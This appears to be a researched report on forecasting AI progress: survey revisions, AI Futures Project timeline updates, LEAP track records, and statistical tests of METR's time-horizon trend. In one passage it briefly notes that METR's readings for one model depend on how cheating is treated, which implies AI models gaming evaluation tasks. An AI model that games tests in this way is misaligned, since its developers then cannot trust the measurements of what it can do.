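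### The same people asked twice

Zhang and colleagues' survey is the only one in the table that can distinguish a change in forecasters' views from a change in who was surveyed. They wrote to 2,652 authors from the 2018 conferences and used 289 answers about human-level AI. Their method of combining those answers gave a 50% chance by 2060, and the same method gave 2058 for the 2016 answers. The difference was not statistically significant, and it is smaller than it looks, because a forecaster who thinks a milestone has a constant chance of arriving each year would have given a date about three years later in the second survey just because the milestone had not arrived in the three years between them.

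Zhang and colleagues also wrote again to all 352 people who had answered in 2016. Of these, 84 replied, and 49 could be matched to their earlier answers. These 49 saw the original definition of HLMI, so the people and the question were the same both times. Their combined forecast moved from 2062 to 2076.

With only 49 people, a shift of that size could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues compared it with the shifts they got from randomly shuffling the two years' answers, and found no significant difference. When they analysed the two wordings separately, forecasts from people who gave probabilities for fixed dates had moved later (p = 0.03), while forecasts from people who gave dates for fixed probabilities had not clearly moved (p = 0.86). The first result isn't strong evidence, because if nothing had changed, at least one of two independent tests would produce a p-value that low about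 6% of the time.

Forecasts of nearer milestones moved earlier. The new respondents in 2019 gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for 13 of 18 milestones. The forecast date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034, and the date for matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for undergraduates, moved 29 years earlier. These shifts occurred even though the stricter wording in 2019 should have produced later dates.

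These shifts are less solid than they look. Forecasts differed significantly between the two samples for only three individual milestones, and only on one of the two statistical tests. The people whom Zhang and colleagues surveyed twice didn't give earlier dates for the milestones overall the second time. Some of their dates were later, which may reflect the harder question. So the earlier dates may partly reflect the newer conference authors being more optimistic than the older ones.

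Zhang and colleagues found no correlation in their 2019 sample between how early people expected the nearer milestones and how early they expected HLMI. At least in 2019, then, a trend in forecasts of the smaller milestones was a poor guide to what the same people would say about HLMI. Researchers could move their dates for novels and mathematics decades earlier and leave their date for HLMI unchanged.

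### The AI Futures Project changes direction twice

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over coding and then improves far beyond human level during 2027. The scenario followed the timeline the group thought most likely, which was earlier than its members' median forecasts. Revised forecasts therefore explain only part of the gap between 2027 and the January 2026 medians.

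During 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts later, mostly because they rebuilt their model. In April 2026, both moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier, and the AI Futures Project said it had told readers to expect updates in both directions.

The group's reasons included a new version of METR's tasks and several new models that had continued the fast growth in time horizons that began in 2024. Kokotajlo therefore cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him, Kokotajlo also reduced the length of the tasks he thought an Automated Coder would need to complete with 80% reliability, from those that take a person three years to those that take one.

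By a rough calculation, about a third of the move in his forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028 came from him changing his mind about the horizon required, not from a faster measured trend. In January he expected a wait of nearly four years. If growth is steady, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 shortens that wait by 27%, or about a year. Cutting the required horizon to a third of its earlier length saves 1.6 doublings, or another six months. Together the two changes account for roughly the whole move.

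In August the group added two ways to forecast the Automated Coder, one from AI companies' revenue and one from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. The simple version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder. Uplift minus one would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

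The three methods gave quite similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging. The agreement might be weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people chose the inputs and today's uplift is very uncertain. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR believes was biased downwards, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of about 4. Changing only the uplift from 1.2 to 4 moves the forecast date for the Automated Coder from spring 2029 to September 2027.

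Other forecasters changed direction at about the same times. The Metaculus community's date for AGI moved later during 2025, and well-known forecasters who revised their dates in early 2026 generally moved them earlier. They were all watching the same new models, so their revisions amount to a few shared reactions to news rather than many independent ones.

### Forecasts that came due

The forecasts that have come due mostly concern benchmarks, company revenue and economic effects. Many come from LEAP, a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events) and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute asks all three groups the same questions. Todd joined the panel in August 2025 and reviewed its track record and his own in October 2026.

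| Quantity | Forecast | What had happened by autumn 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd 32%, most of the panel lower | 94% by September | Much too slow |
| Best LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd 23%, average of the panel lower | 53% by the end of 2025 | Much too slow |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Panel medians 3 to 3.5 hours, Todd 6 hours | 3 hours in April | Panel too slow, Todd on track |
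| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters $90 billion | $100 billion by July | Too slow |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters 4% | 5.7% | Slightly too slow |
| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | Researchers surveyed in December 2024: about 2054 | OpenAI claimed a proof in September | Much too slow if the proof counts |
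| 2016 survey milestones reached by January 2022 | 3.9 expected | 2 reached | Slightly too fast, within the expected range |
| Overall progress in *AI 2027* | The scenario's own pace | About 70 to 90% of that pace | Too fast |
| Effect on GDP and employment by late 2026 | No large effect | No large effect | Correct |

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. AI company leaders were usually a little too optimistic. He suggests that what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

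That ranking doesn't hold for every question. In a survey that opened in April 2026, superforecasters expected an 80% time horizon of 3.5 hours by the end of the year, compared with 3.4 for the experts and 3 for the public. They also expected AI to reach eight hours in 2028, while the experts said 2030 and the public 2037. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the longest 80% horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added Claude Mythos to its published results, with a horizon of more than three hours. People had predicted only weeks earlier that AI would take most of the year to get there.

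The experts' answers are also odd because, as a group, they seem to have expected a sharp slowdown that had not started. Growing from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between 20 April and the end of December means doubling about every seven months, the rate from 2019 to 2025. If the horizon had doubled every four months, it would have reached 6.4 hours, close to Todd's forecast of 6. For the horizon to grow from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours only in 2030, the doubling time would have to lengthen to between two and a half and just over three years. These are medians of separate questions, so perhaps no single expert believed all of this.

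*AI 2027* erred the other way, with numerical predictions for 2025 that were too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared these predictions with what happened and estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a change expected to take ten months would take a little over 15. They judged most of the scenario's descriptive predictions to be on pace.

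The 65% figure depends on how Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged the predictions. Grouping them by category gave 58 to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They think the second method is worse. As more data arrived, their estimate rose to about 75% in July and then to a range of 70 to 90% in August. They are grading their own work, which is a reason for some caution, though they chose the method that gave them the lower score.

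Although this scenario was too fast overall, it greatly underestimated revenue. It projected that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, while Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at around $65 billion.

### Whether the revisions continued, and where they led

Forecasts in the AI Impacts surveys have moved earlier in three consecutive revisions, but three are too few to show that the next one will also be earlier. The only group of forecasters that anyone has tracked individually moved their forecasts later.

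At the end of 2025, someone who expected the AI Futures Project's dates to keep moving later would have been wrong by April. Someone who then expected them to keep moving earlier would have been right in August and again in November, when Kokotajlo said that an intelligence explosion would be "happening in 2027 after all" (quoted in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). Guessing that each revision would go in the same direction as the last was therefore right two times out of three, and random guessing would do at least as well half the time.

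We can't yet tell whether the revisions to the HLMI and Automated Coder forecasts moved them closer to the outcome, because nobody knows when either will arrive. If the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2028, Kokotajlo's April revision took him to the right date and his August revision was slightly too early. If it arrives in 2031, both revisions made his forecast worse, and the move in 2025 to later dates was the better judgement.

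A few old survey milestones can be checked against outcomes. One is AI's mastery of Atari games, which researchers in 2016 expected in late 2033. Respondents in 2019 expected it in 2024, and in March 2020 DeepMind announced a system that reached it. Moving the forecast about ten years earlier cut the error from more than 13 years to about four, but the forecast was still too late. In Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test, this single case would give a K of about 0.4, the remaining error divided by the revision, which is a sign of underreaction.

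A single case is very weak evidence, though, especially this one. Different people gave the two forecasts, and Atari is one of only two milestones that had arrived by January 2022. Forecasts that moved earlier are bound to look good on milestones that came early. The other milestone was poker, which AI won in July 2019, about two years before the 2016 median forecast. Zhang and colleagues left poker out of their survey because AI had already reached that milestone, so there is no revised forecast to check.

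Angry Birds, a video game about knocking down towers, provides a useful contrast. The 2016 respondents expected AI to beat the best human players by mid-2020, and in 2019 the new respondents said late 2022. By June 2022, AI still hadn't done so. The halfway point between the two forecasts is late 2021, and any arrival after that is closer to the second forecast. The revision to a later date was therefore an improvement, and nobody needed to wait for the milestone itself to find out. (Part of the delay may reflect the stricter wording in 2019.)

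Across the whole list, forecasters in 2016 expected about four milestones to arrive by January 2022, with a plausible range of one to seven, and two did. In 2019 they expected 1.65, and one arrived. Zhang and colleagues warn that AI may have been capable of some of the others, such as writing a good history essay, but that nobody had run the required test. Their count may therefore be too low, but it does not support the idea that AI researchers have always underestimated progress.

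### Underestimating progress and underreacting to it

Todd's review shows that most forecasters underestimated AI progress on benchmarks in 2025 and 2026. This doesn't establish that forecasters underreact to new evidence, or that their dates will and should keep moving earlier, because a forecast can be far too low even if the forecaster made full use of the evidence at the time. Only comparing revisions with the outcomes that followed, as Coibion and Gorodnichenko's test does, can show that forecasters revised their forecasts too little.

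Todd's benchmark misses all result from his habit of forecasting about halfway between the old trend and the faster one. That was sensible if the two trends were equally likely to continue. Had progress slowed, his forecasts for FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and time horizons would all have been too high. Because the misses share a cause, they are closer to one or two independent results than to a dozen.

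Todd says he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards, which suggests he learned from his earlier misses. Anyone still adjusting his forecasts upwards because of those misses might therefore have been overcorrecting by then. His revenue forecast, which may prove too high, is slight evidence of this.

The LEAP panel's forecast of time horizons in spring 2026 is harder to excuse. By then the fast trend had lasted about two years, and the AI Futures Project had published its doubling times of 4 and 4.5 months, with its reasons, 18 days before the survey opened. The panel's medians still matched the old seven-month rate. If forecasters in this record were slow to take in public evidence, it was probably here. But this case covers only one quantity, and one unusually strong model, Mythos, heavily influenced the outcome. A fair test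 would compare the panel's revisions with its later errors over many questions and several years.

The verdict also depends on which forecasts one checks. The website AI Forecast Ledger grades the most prominent public predictions about AI. Its *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) covers 11 predictions, five of which had settled by September. Four of the five had failed because they were too optimistic about AI, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that it would make radiologists obsolete. The one that succeeded predicted a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

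People seem to overestimate AI in this list and underestimate it on Todd's benchmarks, but both samples are skewed. Predictions become famous partly because they are extreme, and extreme predictions about AI are usually optimistic. Benchmarks are tests that AI developers are trying to beat, and a panel's median forecast on them will rarely be extreme. The Ledger also gives the same mark to predictions that were a few months too early and those that were decades too early, so some of its failures may be what Todd would call slightly too fast.

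Most forecasters were right to agree with Todd that most of the economy would probably "continue pretty much as normal for a while". This deserves only modest credit, because predicting no large change is easy in most years. Still, if forecasters had been slow to recognise everything about AI, they would likely have missed the economic effects too. Instead, they mostly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at tasks with clear right answers and how much customers would pay for it. Neither mistake shows by itself that their dates for HLMI are too late, because those dates also depend on how much harder the remaining tasks are.

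## Testing a fitted trend in AI capability

Todd's benchmark forecasts were too low because he expected progress to fall between two fitted trends, and it followed the faster one. Forecasters can test trends like these before HLMI arrives, because AI companies release new models every few months and evaluators measure them. A good test checks whether the trend predicts later measurements and whether those measurements track the outcome people want to forecast, such as AI taking over the work of programmers.

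### From task results to a time horizon

Many fitted trends start from METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and a technical note from March by METR (2026) describe how the organisation calculates it:

1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The version it introduced in January 2026 has 228.
2. It times skilled people on the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful attempts, so times of two and eight hours give a task length of four hours. Where it has no usable times, it relies on estimates.
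3. An AI model attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a failure.
4. METR fits a curve for the model's chance of success on a task of length t, p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β). It chooses the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely.
5. At t = h the curve gives 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two figures imply a β of about 0.58. The curve predicts a success rate of 71% on one-hour tasks and 33% on sixteen-hour tasks.

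METR estimates the uncertainty by randomly resampling its tasks and attempts many times and refitting the curve each time. The intervals are wide because few tasks are long. Only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR has human completion times for just five of those.

Until March 2026, the calculation also mistakenly included an extra term in the fit, which made every curve slightly too flat. This raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones, so it probably made growth look a little too fast. Correcting the mistake cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

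### How the starting year changes the doubling time

To get from horizons to a trend, METR plots leading models' horizons against their release dates, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same space, and fits a straight line. If the line rises by one doubling every 100 days, the doubling time is 100 days. In January METR (2026) published doubling times for three starting years, on both its old and its new tasks:

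| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 195.8 days | 196.5 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 165.3 days | 130.8 days | 6.9 times |
| 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days | 17 times |

(METR did not run models from before 2023 on the new tasks, so the new figure for 2019 onwards uses their old results.)

The starting year matters so much because progress was uneven. METR's January estimates for the March and November 2023 versions of GPT-4 are 3.5 and 3.6 minutes, so there was almost no growth over those eight months. A line fitted from 2023 includes that flat period, which a line fitted from 2024 leaves out. Someone who picks the starting year after looking at the chart can therefore report growth of either 3.6 or 17 times a year from the same measurements.

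The choice of tasks also affects the fitted trend. On the new tasks, METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for the first GPT-4 fell by 35%, which made the trend line since 2023 steeper. METR thinks the two sets of tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty.

Errors in the human times have less effect on the trend. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend allowing for uncertainty in those times, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%. A systematic error could still make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every task's length is overestimated by the same factor, the line moves up but its slope stays the same. The slope would be wrong if more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler could not test this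 without more data from METR.

### Checking the trend against Claude Opus 4.6

METR's January figure for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, is 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 73 days later. A trend with a doubling time of D days predicts a horizon for the new model of

320 × 2^(73/D) minutes.

That gives 414 minutes at the rate since 2019, 471 at the rate since 2023 and 566 at the rate since 2024. METR measured 719 minutes, so all three predictions were too low and the fastest trend came closest.

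Opus 4.5's interval includes 719 minutes, so METR could not have ruled out a horizon that long for that model. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which starts below 320 minutes. Taken alone, the two intervals do not establish that the horizon grew. They somewhat overstate the doubt about growth, because both models attempted largely the same tasks and an unrepresentative set would have affected both estimates. METR's David Rein nevertheless stressed to readers that the measurement is "extremely noisy."

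The figures are also not strictly comparable, because only the 719 includes METR's correction. If the correction lowered Opus 4.5's figure of 320 by the full 20%, the starting point would be 256 minutes and the fastest trend would predict 453, which would widen the gap between prediction and measurement.

Other reasonable choices make the gap smaller, as METR's March note explains. Some of the tasks are public, and Opus 4.6 did unusually well on a few of them. METR tried leaving these out. It also tried adjusting for noise in the human times, and pretending that the model had passed every task under 15 minutes, because a few failures on easy tasks can distort the whole curve:

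| Treatment of Opus 4.6's results | 50% horizon | Closest prediction |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 719 minutes | 566 (trend since 2024) |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as passed | About 540 minutes | 566 (trend since 2024) |
| Adjusted for noise in human times | 458 minutes | 471 (trend since 2023) |
| Private tasks only | 431 minutes | 414 (trend since 2019) |

Any of the three trends can therefore look best. A strict comparison would apply each treatment to Opus 4.5 as well, but most of the treatments change other models' results much less.

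The result for Opus 4.6 is mild evidence that growth had not stalled in early 2026. It does not show which growth rate was right, mainly because 73 days is too short for the three predictions to differ much. The highest prediction is only 1.4 times the lowest, while the top of the interval for Opus 4.5 is 4.3 times the bottom. The predictions would take about eleven months to differ by a factor of 4.3.

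### Hold-out tests and naive forecasts

Predicting Opus 4.6 from earlier models is a small hold-out test, in which an analyst hides part of the data, fits a trend to the rest and compares the trend's predictions with the hidden part. METR ran a different hold-out test in March. It removed one group of similar tasks at a time, refitted each model's curve and predicted the results on the missing group. A version that gave every model's curve the same steepness predicted best. This test helps METR choose a curve but cannot show whether growth will continue, because the hidden results are no later than the others.

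To test the trend over time, an analyst has to leave later models out of the fit. She might fit the line to models released before 2024 and predict the time horizons of the 2024 models, then add those models to the fit and predict the horizons of the 2025 models. For each forecast, she should use the horizons METR had published by the forecast date. METR first estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 138 minutes and later revised it to 214, so using the later figure would give the forecaster information that nobody had in 2025.

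GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began releasing in September 2026, 283 days after Opus 4.5, allows a longer check. The three trends predict horizons of about 14, 24 and 49 hours for it. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, says METR now finds that Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours, the trend since 2024 again came closest, though its prediction of 49 hours was slightly too high this time.

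This is better evidence than the Opus 4.6 result because the predictions are further apart, but it is not conclusive. METR used a new set of tasks, and the starting point may be wrong. If the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 729 minutes, the top of its interval, even the slowest trend would predict 33 hours. Refitting the whole line instead of starting from one model would reduce the error from the starting point. METR's disputed readings for GPT-5.6 Sol cannot fill the gap between the two models, because METR found that they depend heavily on how cheating is treated.

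A trend should also predict better than a naive forecast, a simple rule that needs no judgement, such as predicting that tomorrow's weather will be like today's. For a quantity that has grown for years, "no change" is too easy to beat. It missed Opus 4.6's 719-minute result by 1.17 doublings, and every growth rate did better. The long-run trend is a more demanding standard. It missed by 0.80 doublings, while the trend since 2024 missed by 0.35. On private tasks alone, however, the long-run trend was closer, missing by 0.06 doublings compared with 0.39 for the newer trend. Showing that recent acceleration improves forecasts requires many such comparisons, with the scoring method fixed in advance.

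METR chose an exponential curve because it fitted the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line in hours or a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR rejected an S-shaped curve, which levels off, because growth had shown no sign of slowing. The early part of an S-shaped curve looks exponential, so small differences in the data would produce very different estimates of the ceiling. The exponential's good fit to past data therefore does not rule out a later slowdown.

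### Will a faster trend last?

Forecasters often have to choose between persistence, where a recent faster trend continues, and reversion, where growth returns to its older rate. The ECI provides a test case. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI used data to December 2025 and found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. The older rate was therefore about 8 points a year.

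The ECI and METR's time horizons agree quite well on the size of the change. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam uses the rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, 15 points a year means a doubling every four months, and 8 points a year means one every seven and a half. Both measures cover many of the same models and use clearly defined tests, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

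At the end of 2025, a forecaster had reason to expect the fast trend to persist, because it had lasted about 20 months and had a plausible cause. Companies were using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful attempts, to improve it at coding and mathematics, where software can check the answers. That cause also gave her a reason to expect progress to revert to the slower trend. Spending on a new training method can grow quickly while it is a small part of the budget, but its growth must slow once it is a large part.

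A trend is also likely to revert when the apparent change is partly luck. People notice a trend when it has been unusually fast, and they may compare it with a period that was unusually slow. For example, METR warned in its November report on faster progress at Anthropic that growth in the 2023–2025 baseline may have been unusually low (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

A break test checks whether two trend lines fit the data better than one by more than chance would explain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst has scores for 20 models. One line leaves a total squared error of 10, and separate lines before and after April 2024 leave 6. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the test compares the improvement for each of the two extra parameters with the remaining error for each of the 16 spare data points:

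F = [(10 − 6) / 2] / [6 / 16] = 5.3.

If she had chosen April 2024 before seeing the scores, an F above about 3.6 would be significant at the usual 5% level. If she tried every possible date and kept the one that fit best, she would be more likely to find a break by chance, so the threshold would be about 5.9 and the same data would not reach it.

Even a real break may not last, so later scores are more useful. Epoch AI's figures are 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Starting from GPT-5, the faster trend would give a score of about 166 by Astra's release date, while a return to the earlier trend would give between 158 and 159. Astra's score clearly fits the faster trend better. This is only partly a hold-out test, because Epoch AI's finding already used scores from late 2025. It also covers just one further year and does not show what will happen when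 spending on the new methods can no longer grow so quickly.

A break is sometimes a single jump rather than a lasting change of speed. If the ECI jumps by 5 points and then carries on at 15 points a year, it stays 5 points above the old line. If growth instead rises from 15 to 20 points a year, the gap is 5 points after one year and 15 after three. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could support a single jump at Claude Mythos with no other change of speed, but he thinks the scores of its unreleased models rule that out.

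The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos is not far off the general ECI trend. Anthropic could still have sped up, because a company can speed up for a while without moving the whole field's trend. Naam observes that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

A forecaster who can't decide between METR's slow trend (since 2019) and its fast trend (since 2024) may use the growth rate halfway between them. That rate is a doubling every 122 days, or four months, which is also the doubling time Kokotajlo adopted in April. It predicts a time horizon of 42 hours a year after Opus 4.5, compared with 19 hours on the slow trend and 93 on the fast one. This compromise avoids the largest possible miss. But if she thinks that one of the two trends will hold and doesn't know which, her stated range should include both 19 and 93 hours, because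 a single figure of 42 would leave out most of what she believes.

### Benchmark tasks and real work

A fitted trend can predict the next horizon perfectly and still be a poor guide to whether AI can do a researcher's job. Naam argued in November 2026 that this had already happened, using data from Google and OpenAI on how often their systems succeed at real tasks of different lengths. At an 80% success rate, he found a horizon of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

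Naam compares these figures with the 80% horizons that the models' ECI scores would imply on METR's tasks. The implied horizons are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. He says the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated real task lengths more than a hundredfold.

Part of that gap probably arises because METR times people who are new to each task, like a freelancer in the first week of a job. Someone who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applies, a gap of about three times remains for OpenAI and about four times for Google. Some of the rest probably comes from the messiness of real work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of how its tasks differ from such work: software scores every task, none involves working with other agents, few involve scarce resources, and few have penalties for mistakes.

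A constant gap would delay a forecast without changing the trend. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or a delay of 20 months at four months per doubling. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict.

OpenAI's own figures suggest a more complicated answer. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports success rates for two lengths of research task. The horizons in this table are a rough calculation that fits METR's curve to those rates, taking the middle of each range as 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

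| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | About 50 minutes | About 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | About 13 minutes | About 16 minutes |

By this calculation, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to the benchmark trend, while the 80% horizon barely moved. Success doubled on the shorter tasks but grew about 2.7-fold on the longer ones, which makes the fitted curve flatter. The 80% figures are especially uncertain because they come from extending a curve from tasks of several hours down to tasks of minutes. The mix of tasks may also have changed as researchers handed over harder work. Success rates can also be compared directly, without the curve. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in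 March, so at that level of success, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months.

Naam's slow growth and METR's fast growth could thus both be right, at different success rates. METR finds similar trends at 50% and 80% on its own tasks, so OpenAI's workplace may differ from the benchmark in this respect. Marcus objects that one can learn little about reliability from a 50% success rate. How much reliability matters depends on the work. A programmer can run an agent four times and keep the version that passes the tests, but someone who can't easily tell good work from bad needs the agent to be right the first time.

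METR agrees with many of these objections. In a note on the limits of METR's method (METR, 2026), one of the main authors writes that many readers overstate the precision of the horizons and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support, though he still believes in the core results. METR also warns on its tracker that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of a professional's normal work, and that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when it is checked automatically.

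METR's newest measurements, from 20 November, include more of the kind of work that was missing. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, evaluated public models on abilities relevant to AI research. Faisal reports that the time horizon is still doubling, about every 3.6 months. But the models' judgement lagged behind. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

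METR has also tried to measure research output more directly. Its "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which an AI agent and a human achieve the same improvement. The agent is the better choice only for smaller budgets. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. Six AI models had up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. This is an improvement, but the series starts at zero and has too few positive values to calculate a doubling time.

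### What horizon would be enough?

To turn a fitted trend into a date, a forecaster also needs a threshold, the level at which the outcome arrives. Nobody knows the threshold for automated coding. The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says it is unclear what time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite horizon does. In April, the project had still called METR's trend the best single piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation.

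Fast growth reduces how much an uncertain threshold affects the forecast date. If the required horizon is ten times longer than a forecaster thinks, AI needs another 3.3 doublings, which adds 13 months at four months per doubling or 23 months at seven. But without better evidence about the threshold, the date would still be uncertain by a year or more even if the trend were measured perfectly.

The AI Futures Project also says that people strongly disagree about whether growth will be superexponential, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. Naam puts Claude Mythos's 80% horizon at four hours. If an Automated Coder needs a horizon of one working year, or 2,000 hours, the gap is 500-fold, or about nine doublings. At a steady four months each, those doublings would take 36 months. If the first took four months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before,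 they would take about 25 months.

On that second path, the doubling times never add up to more than 40 months, so every finite horizon arrives within that time. Raising the required horizon from one working year to three adds about two months, compared with six on the steady path. Existing measurements are too noisy to distinguish a 10% shortening of each doubling time from no shortening. If automated coding depends on judgement that METR's original tasks do not test, such as knowing which problem is worth solving, AI could pass any horizon on those tasks without becoming an Automated Coder.

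## Judging a forecast before its outcome is known

A fitted trend can't show whether a forecast date for automated coding is right unless the threshold is known. To judge a forecast that won't resolve for years, people have to check something they can observe sooner. They may look at the forecaster's record on shorter questions, at nearer events on which rival views differ, at what other skilled forecasters think, or at whether her probabilities are consistent with one another. Each check depends on a premise linking it to the distant outcome. If that premise is false, a forecaster can pass the check and still be badly wrong.

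### From short questions to long ones

Most people start with the forecaster's track record, reasoning that someone who did well on questions that resolve within a year or two, such as those in LEAP, deserves more trust on questions about 2040. This assumes that the same skill applies to both short-range and long-range forecasts. Testing that assumption requires long-range forecasts whose target dates have already passed. Hold-out tests of fitted trends involve a similar inference, from predicting the next model's results to predicting a distant milestone.

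Luke Muehlhauser searched for long-range forecasts on behalf of Open Philanthropy but could learn little from those he found. Most were vague or hard to check and didn't state a confidence level, so he couldn't judge their calibration. He could rarely compare the forecasts with a simple method, such as extending the previous trend, so he couldn't tell whether the successful ones had been difficult to make. As far as he could discover, nobody connected with the best-known studies had ever checked the forecasts afterward, so the forecasters had little reason to be careful.

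He thought Tetlock's work came closest to what he needed, and its 25-year forecasts were due by 2022. But he questioned how far results on carefully chosen questions would apply to Open Philanthropy's hurried, often imprecise forecasts about its grants.

### Nuclear weapons and national borders

Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues finally scored those forecasts in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. In 1988, 13 forecasters estimated the probability that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them countries, would openly declare itself a nuclear power and confirm this with a test explosion. They gave estimates for the next 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, 34 forecasters did the same and also considered 40 possible secessions and border changes. Four of the 1988 group and 11 of the 1997 group specialised in nuclear weapons, and nine of the 1997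 group specialised in border disputes.

These are their average Brier scores, next to those of a rule that always predicts no change:

| Topic and forecaster | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: specialists | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons: "no change" | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
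| Borders: others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: "no change" | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Accuracy fell as the forecasts looked further ahead, but the forecasters still beat the rule at 25 years. The nuclear specialists did so without giving every country a high probability. On average, they gave 72% to the countries that declared themselves nuclear powers within 25 years and 9% to the rest, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%.

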